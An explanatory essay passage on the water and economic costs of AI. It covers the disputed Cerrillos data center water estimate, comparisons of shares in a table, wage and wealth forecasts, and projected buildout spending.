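Masley describes the Cerrillos figure as 4,500 times too high. The units account for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from his view that 169 liters per second was the most the site could legally draw, and that it would use about a fifth of that, as a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit does. Hao replies that there is no standard reduction to apply to a building that doesn't exist yet, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish region for 48 percent more water for three data centers.

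The choice of comparison changes the picture as much as the choice of discount:

| Water used by the data center | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 5.33 billion liters a year | Homes in Cerrillos | 105% |
| Maximum, 5.33 billion liters a year | The whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people | 10% |
| Masley's estimate, about 1.4 billion liters a year | The whole water system | 3% |

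Masley's post gives his estimate as 1.77 billion liters, but a million gallons a day comes to 1.38 billion liters a year. The share rounds to 3 percent with either figure.

This is consistent with five drops per prompt. At 0.26 milliliters each, the maximum would cool 56 billion prompts a day. The water would all come from one local system, even though people around the world could send the prompts. An amount that is negligible in a national total can therefore be a serious demand on a town, especially on the hottest days, when cooling takes the most water. Chile was also in its ninth year of severe drought when Google applied.

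The corrected ratio may be more worrying than the wrong one. A reader of Hao and Masley's exchange observed that if a supply could provide a thousand times what residents use, their use would barely affect it. If the data center needs about as much as the residents do, the two could compete for the supply.

### Who gains, who pays and how fast use is growing

Correct totals don't show how gains and costs are divided. In Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18 percent growth, the fastest in the table, wages fall by about 85 percent, so most workers could be worse off. In the survey's scenario of rapid AI progress, economists expected the richest tenth of US households to hold 80 percent of all wealth by 2050, and about 10 million people to lose work because of AI. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

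Some of the costs fall on people who may never use AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that AI companies' demand has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that buyers of consumer electronics are starting to pay more as a result. Furman adds that the extra spending keeps interest rates higher, which holds back industries such as housing.

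A single year's total also goes out of date quickly. The 33-fold fall in energy per prompt would cut Google's total 33-fold if people sent the same number of prompts, but leave it unchanged if they sent 33 times as many. Companies are planning for much more use. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, compared with about 2.5 percent now.
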